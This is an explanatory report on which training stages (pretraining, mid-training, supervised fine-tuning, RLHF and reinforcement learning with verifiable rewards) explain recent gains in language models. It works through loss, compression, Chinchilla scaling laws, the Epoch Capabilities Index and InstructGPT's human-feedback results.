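# Which training methods explain recent progress in general-purpose language models

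## How language models are trained and how their ability is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Their developers first train them to predict text, then train them further on example answers, on people's judgements of answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. The models' ability has risen fast, and faster still since about 2024. Researchers disagree about which kind of training produced the rise, and about whether a model that performs well understands the language it produces.

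### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

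Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

The *pretraining loss* measures how good the predictions are. For each token in some unseen text, take the probability that the model gave to it, take minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented:

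| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to about 7.82, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.61. A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of 0, and halving a token's probability adds 0.69 to its entry. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08 and left the other probabilities unchanged, the loss would fall to 2.15.

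*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 13.6, which means the model does as well as one that had narrowed every choice down to 13.6 equally likely tokens. The better model's perplexity is 8.5. Because loss and perplexity determine each other, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposes perplexity as a common measure for all developers.

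Comparing models by loss or perplexity requires using the same test text and accounting for differences in vocabulary. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary. A model that cuts words into smaller tokens makes more predictions per sentence, and many of them, such as the end of a half-finished word, are easy. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how often it succeeds at a task. How closely prediction tracks the ability to do useful work has to be tested separately.

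### The training stages

The stages below follow the order in Lambert's (2026) lecture slides on current practice, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. Human feedback comes before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as is usual.

1. *Pretraining* uses web text on a very large scale, and its signal is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. The outcome is the *base model*, which continues text but has had no training in following instructions.
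2. *Mid-training* keeps the same signal but moves to selected data: the highest-quality web text, together with worked reasoning.
3. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on example answers to prompts, and the signal is again token by token: how probable the model makes each token of the example.
4. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the model on answers that it writes itself, and the signal is a score from a *reward model*, a second model fitted to people's choices between answers.
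5. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts at tasks such as mathematics and code, and the signal is whether a program finds the result correct.

SFT, RLHF and RLVR make up *post-training*. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT teach a model to reproduce existing text, whereas RLHF and RLVR score text the model produces.

In practice, training stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them. According to Lambert, mid-training overlaps strongly with SFT because both may use worked reasoning to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with SFT on reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT on a filtered selection of the model's own answers, then reinforcement learning again. In 2026, several laboratories added a step in which they train separate specialist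 models for different domains, then train one final model to match all of them on text that the final model generates. Some gains come from outside training. Raschka gives separate credit to the *harness*, the software around a model that lets it apply what it has learned.

### From BERT to the models of late 2026

Google's BERT (2018) learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, an objective called masked language modelling. Researchers then fine-tuned a copy for each task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used next-token prediction on a much larger scale, and it could attempt many tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.

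InstructGPT, which OpenAI released early in 2022, set the pattern for post-training: SFT on human demonstrations, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released to the general public in November 2022. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) were the first *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published the training method. As a preliminary step, DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT.

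Progress since then has been fast. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed the most capable model for about a year. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 2nd of 148 models at its release in November 2025; a later copy of Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page ranks it 65th of 248.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on Epoch AI's general index from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Early in 2026, Opus 4.5 solved under 10% of the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5, released that June, solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two versions of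 Google's Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an offline test in which even GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

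A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. It can't separate models that all score near zero, or the best models once they all score near 100%, when it is called *saturated*. Benchmarks are useful only for a short time because models improve quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to stay hard, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). As a result, no single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-3 to Fable 5.2.

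The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. If some models have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as one tested only on the old.

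In the version that Epoch AI now uses, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the component benchmarks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 should lift a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical procedure fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It uses only benchmark results, not release dates or computing power, so it does not assume a trend over time.

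Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks, according to one copy of its overview. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time.

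| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 105 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139 | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

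The scores up to GPT-5 come from a dataset that Epoch AI extended backwards to include older models. The early scores are rough, with an interval for InstructGPT that runs from 80 to 112. Scores also change as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169 by November, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

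A single score also hides how a model's ability varies by subject. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics alone, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI concedes will inflate some scores. Test results also differ from performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google report from internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. This is a serious objection to using the index to forecast what models can do in an office, but it matters less for comparing one model with another.

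The choice of test tasks matters to the dispute over which training methods explain recent progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), show progress speeding up, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An index based on essays or legal advice might lead to different conclusions about how much each training stage contributed.

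### Three meanings of "explains"

The statement that a training stage explains recent progress can mean at least three things. It can mean that the stage changed when the trend changed, that the ability disappears without that stage, or that extra computing power produces the most improvement when used in that stage.

A hypothetical laboratory releases one model a year and scores each on the same 100 tasks. The 2021, 2022 and 2023 models score 20, 24 and 28. In 2024 the laboratory adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 models score 36, 44 and 52. It then repeats the 2026 training several times, each time either leaving out one stage or giving one stage an extra unit of computing power.

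| Stage | Score of the 2026 model without it | Gain from one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mid-training | 45 | 2 |
| RLVR | 46 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), pretraining and mid-training each explain the progress in a different sense. The yearly gain doubled from 4 points to 8 when RLVR arrived. Removing pretraining would reduce ability the most. Mid-training produces the largest gain for the resources used, perhaps because the laboratory has put few resources into it so far.

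The example also shows how each test can mislead. At the old pace the 2026 model would have scored 40, so the speed-up added 12 points, but leaving out RLVR lowers the score by only 6. Something else must have changed around 2024, such as a larger pretraining budget. The losses from removing each stage (52, 7 and 6) add up to 65, more than the model's whole score. The later stages work only on top of pretraining, so these losses can't be treated as each stage's share of the score.

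The timing evidence has the same weakness. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record ECI scores and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it, but the 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis sorted the record-setting models by type instead and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares possible causes by date. RLHF arrived in 2022, too early to fit, while o1-preview came out months after the break, and several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster line. Even matching dates would not isolate one cause, because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and the use of more computing power when answering all arrived within the same few months.

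The break may be more than one event. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), looks at each company separately and finds that progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. The two speedups could have the same cause, which affected the companies at different times, or they could have different causes.

Removing a training stage gives cleaner evidence of its effect, when someone has the resources to run the experiment. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The same test is unnecessary for pretraining because a network with random parameters writes random tokens and almost never solves a problem, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has almost nothing to reward. The effect of RLVR itself is harder to isolate by comparing models with and without it,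 because the base model's mid-training may already have included worked reasoning. Lambert considers it unclear whether a "true base model", with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists.

The public evidence on how much each training stage improves a model is mostly about how much computing power the stage receives. Lambert reproduces estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pretraining fell from 67% of computing power to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026. The laboratories evidently expected a good return from the shift. But a stage's large share of computing power does not show that adding more there would help most, because a laboratory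 that had divided its computing power perfectly would gain the same from one more unit in any stage, whatever the shares.

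## The case that pretraining does most of the work

Pretraining takes a shrinking share of the laboratories' computing power, but Pachocki argues that it still supplies most of what models can do. In his account, the separate techniques developers use for separate abilities mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one simpler process: training a network to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of data. On this view, the way to track progress in AI is to measure how well each new base model compresses text. By that measure, pretraining has not stalled. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

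### Prediction as compression

A lossless compressor turns text into fewer bits (zeros and ones), from which another program can recover the text exactly. It gives shorter codes to more likely text, so it needs a probability for each piece. A language model supplies those probabilities. A token with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

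In the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", the three words after "I" have the invented probabilities 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02. A method called arithmetic coding represents the three words as a number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among all possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "really" gets a stretch 0.05 wide. It then divides that stretch in the same way, so "like" gets 40% of it, which is 0.02, and "chocolate" gets 2% of what remains, which is 0.0004. Any number inside this last stretch identifies the three words. Each bit of a binary number halves the range in which the number can lie. Getting from 1 down to 0.0004 takes about 11.3 halvings, so the message needs about 11.3 bits, or 3.76 bits per token. The receiver runs the same model, works out the same stretches and reads the words back.

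The three words and the spaces before them take 176 bits when stored as ordinary text at 8 bits per character. The figure of 3.76 is the earlier loss of 2.61 converted to bits by dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). The better model, which gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08, saves exactly 2 bits. Training that lowers the loss on a text shortens the compressed file by the same proportion.

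Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested how well Alibaba's Qwen3 language models could compress a megabyte of news articles published a year after the models. The standard compressor gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, and the newer zstd needed 2.47. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80, and the 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60.

However, the receiver also needs the model. Even the smallest one takes up 600 megabytes, and counting it raises the compressed size to about 4,800 bits per byte, far worse than no compression. Greene estimates that the small model compresses better than zstd only on collections larger than 2.88 gigabytes. The sender can avoid sending the model by starting from an untrained network that the receiver can reproduce. Both sides then train their copies in step on each piece of text after it arrives. The total message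 length is the sum of the losses over the training run, so a model that learns quickly compresses its own training data well.

The usual argument for why a good compressor should be able to do mathematics is that text contains the results of many kinds of thinking, and predicting it well requires something that does the same work. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning". The next word after "the capital of Mongolia is" depends on geography, the next digit after "37 × 21 =" on arithmetic, and the next line of a program on what the program is for. One objective covers all of these tasks without anyone having to list them. The team that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 similarly reasoned that a model which predicts unseen text well must have discovered structure in the data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens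 up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to plan large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and it carries the name of their model, Chinchilla:

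L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third for finite data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, the parameter term is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083, and the token term is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding these to the constant 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used a similar amount of computing power, but had four times as many parameters (280 billion) and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Gopher was too large for the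 amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter.

Besiroglu and colleagues later recovered the underlying data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla these constants give 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97, so the total hardly changes, but the penalty for finite data is less than half as large. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so adding 1% more parameters takes as much extra compute as adding 1% more tokens. Under the original constants, the extra tokens would have lowered Chinchilla's loss 1.6 times as much as the extra parameters, which contradicts the DeepMind paper's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Under the new constants the two gains are almost equal,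 as they should be when compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens.

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla rule, because it minimises only the compute used in training. With the refitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla reaches the same loss after about 3.65 trillion tokens. Training it takes 30% more compute, but it then uses half as much compute for each token it reads or writes. Reasoning models generate many tokens, both during reinforcement learning and in use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say this is why frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text as the rule recommends. According to figures in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 675 for each of its 49 billion active parameters (the ones it uses at a time). The smaller V4 Flash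 trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter. These ratios are only roughly comparable with Chinchilla's, because Chinchilla used all of its parameters for every token.

Scaling laws made pretraining a dependable investment because a laboratory could forecast a model's loss before paying to train it. But increasing size alone becomes expensive. Under the refitted formula, halving the penalties for limited parameters and limited text takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, or nearly 50 times the computing power. However, the formula's constants were fitted to one set of methods and one dataset, and a laboratory that improves either gets a lower loss for the same computing power.

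### Better data and better methods

Patel and Han tried to find out whether better methods or better data had improved pretraining more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published set of methods for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's methods and ending with those of OLMo 2, an open model. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to select the text most likely to help in training. Patel and Han then trained small models with combinations of methods and datasets from different years.

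Losses could not be compared fairly because the models had learned from different text, so the comparison used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching to the newer data cut the computing power needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and switching to the newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were nearly independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 combination of data and methods is about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 one.

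Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the available memory. A test at a small, fixed budget can't detect that. Data quality may also matter less at large scale. A small model wastes its limited capacity on bad text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro took almost a million times as many operations as training the largest models in the experiment. The 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore good evidence about small models but weak evidence about what improved GPT or Claude. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data (text written by other models), which the laboratories use widely.

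Magic, a small company that builds coding models, claims much larger savings for its own methods. It says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for around $0.5 million, and that a run ten times larger beat every public base model at predicting unseen text. The claimed advantage over V4 Pro ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose the test texts and had tuned its training data towards software and AI research, so the figures probably overstate its advantage. The company attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, training procedure, objective and data selection. To test a change, it trains three models that span a hundredfold range of computing power and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will still help at full size. Magic found that many changes that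 improve tiny models don't help large ones, which is another reason for caution about Patel and Han's split.

### From loss to benchmark scores

The case for pretraining depends on evidence that models that compress text better are also more capable. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 public base models from many organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode three collections of text: web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They used the newest text available, to avoid text the models had been trained on, and gave every model the same amount of context. They then compared these measurements with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

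In all three subjects the points fell close to a straight line, with correlations between −0.94 and −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect line. Across the general-purpose models, the line's prediction of a model's overall average score was typically off by about 3 percentage points. The relation held across models with different sizes, vocabularies and training data, which earlier work on single model families had not shown. However, Huang and colleagues focused on base models because a fine-tuned model no longer predicts ordinary text well, so the result can't show how much post-training adds. All of the models also date from before the first reasoning model.

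In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov ran a related test on 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base model. A linear formula using that loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It made little difference whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material. Loss therefore still tracks ability after reinforcement learning, but of two models with equal loss, the later one tends to score higher.

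Shared vocabulary is a less flattering explanation for part of the link between pretraining and benchmark scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that scores follow a crude measure of this overlap. The measure converts the frequency of each benchmark word in the training text to bits, then averages over the benchmark. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the training text counts for about 10 bits, and one in 4,000 for about 12, so the average is low when the training text often uses the benchmark's words. The measure ignores word order and meaning, and requires no model.

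Kim and colleagues trained models of 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters on four web datasets, using the same methods each time. On all ten benchmarks, models scored higher when the vocabulary of their training data was closer to the benchmark's. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages, did best on school science questions. Models trained on C4, an older and supposedly inferior dataset, did best on two tests of everyday common sense, where C4's vocabulary was a closer match.

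Because the datasets also differ in other ways, Kim and colleagues then varied the word match within a single dataset. They ranked the documents in DCLM, another web dataset, by how well their words matched seven chosen benchmarks. They kept different shares of the documents, from 20% to 100%, and trained a model on each selection for the same number of tokens. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in the match, with a correlation of −0.997. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

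This experiment shows that a developer's choice of training text can raise a benchmark score without making the model better in general. Some of the 12-fold saving that Patel and Han attribute to data may come from the same effect, since they also tested small models mostly on multiple-choice questions. But the finding does not extend easily to frontier models. Familiar wording helps directly in these tests because a base model picks whichever listed answer it finds most probable, but it helps much less when a model has to write a long proof or a working program.

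### Predicting well and doing well

Loss does not measure success at tasks, although Raschka notes how well OpenAI's figures match the performance users perceive. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it was otherwise. Loss is also averaged over all tokens, so it can barely change when a model gets worse at predicting the most important ones. Halving the probability of one crucial token in a 1,000-token text raises the loss by only 0.0007, but a proof might depend on that token.

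Loss also covers only one stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it therefore misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Written-out reasoning does not lower perplexity, by Pachocki's own account as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss therefore misses whatever a model gains by working through a problem before it answers. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher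 Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Even when a scaling law forecasts the next model's loss, it can't predict what that model will be able to do.

Defenders of pretraining reply that loss tracks ability well in practice, and that later training achieves more when it starts from a better base model. The GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, said, "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". Magic ran a small test of the second claim by giving two of its own base models a short period of reinforcement learning on mathematics, then testing them on 400 unpublished competition problems. The model with the higher loss solved 31%, and the one with the lower loss solved 72%. This supports the reply, but the better model also received about ten times as much reinforcement learning, because Magic compared the models at the same share of each one's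 pretraining.

In the same results, lower loss did not always mean a higher benchmark score. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicts worked mathematical solutions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro does (0.619 bits per byte against 0.678), but it solved 27% of the competition problems, while V4 Pro solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nemotron's post-training was weaker. That would be consistent with Pachocki's thesis, since a developer may make poor use of a good base model. But almost any gain at an unchanged loss could be explained the same way, so the thesis is hard to refute with loss figures and benchmark scores alone. Testing it would require finding out whether the base model could already solve the problems before reinforcement learning began.

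## The case that human feedback made models generally capable

GPT-3 had many abilities that were hard to use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It replied with three more story prompts. This was a reasonable prediction of the text that would follow, since a web page with one writing prompt often has others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, wrote the story. The second view of where the gains came from is that this further training turned text predictors into general-purpose models.

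### How RLHF works

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then used comparisons instead of examples, because people can often choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The data are noisy, since two contractors agreed on which answer in a pair was better only about 73% of the time.

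The second step fits the reward model, whose score for an answer is a number r. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores one answer a point above another, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Pretraining uses the same loss to predict tokens instead of people's choices. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters. In a test of how well such models generalise, they predicted 72% of the choices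 of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% of the choices of other contractors.

The third step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, which is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each answer y that the new model writes to a prompt x, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability, then average over answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of disagreement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known exact solution to this problem:

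new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers and that β is 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

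The products add up to 2.28, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The model now usually gives the better answer, B. Always giving B would earn a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.80, for a net 0.20, which is no better than leaving the model unchanged. The mixture in the table earns a reward of 0.65 minus a penalty of 0.24, for a net 0.41.

An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. A neural network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very improbable answer still needs a much higher reward than a common one to become as likely. If B had started at one in a million, it would need a reward about seven points above A's to become as likely as A.

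This property is the mathematical basis for the suspicion that RLHF only changes the probabilities of answers the base model could already write, but it is a weaker argument about real training runs than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalty itself ruled out very little. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a network on some prompts changes its answers to others.

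Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution shows that the reward gap between two answers equals β times the difference between their log probability ratios. In the example, that is 0.5 × (ln(0.65/0.2) − ln(0.35/0.8)), which recovers the original gap of 1. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the language model directly on the comparisons, as in ordinary fine-tuning. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at summarising and at answering single requests.

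A language model can also make the comparisons, following criteria that people have written. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude with this kind of AI feedback. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about which answer was better 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. According to Lambert, developers now run many rounds in which a reward model or a language model judge scores new answers. People therefore supply only the criteria for much of today's "human" feedback.

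### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

InstructGPT is still the best evidence that human feedback is important. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where every fact should come from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

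SFT accounts for only part of the gain. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had received only SFT 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different collection of academic language tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly 80% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and short questions. By the contractors' count, such tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

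The two training stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, doing more of this training was a better use of resources than building a larger model. For 2022, this is good evidence that human feedback explains progress in one of the three senses, that of where extra computing power produces the most improvement. But the evidence measures improvement by people's preferences, and people may also prefer an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident.

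ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, then turned language models from a specialist tool into a mass product within months. This leap in use is poor evidence about the training method, although supporters of this view can fairly say that the public ignored GPT-3 for two years and adopted its successor once it did what people asked. InstructGPT models had already become the default for OpenAI's business customers and software developers by January 2022, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), but no comparable surge followed. ChatGPT added a free web page and a conversational format that November.

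### Test scores before and after

OpenAI itself suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out with prompts. Researchers call this *elicitation*. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

If RLHF had raised ability in general, scores on standard benchmarks should have risen too. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

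| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
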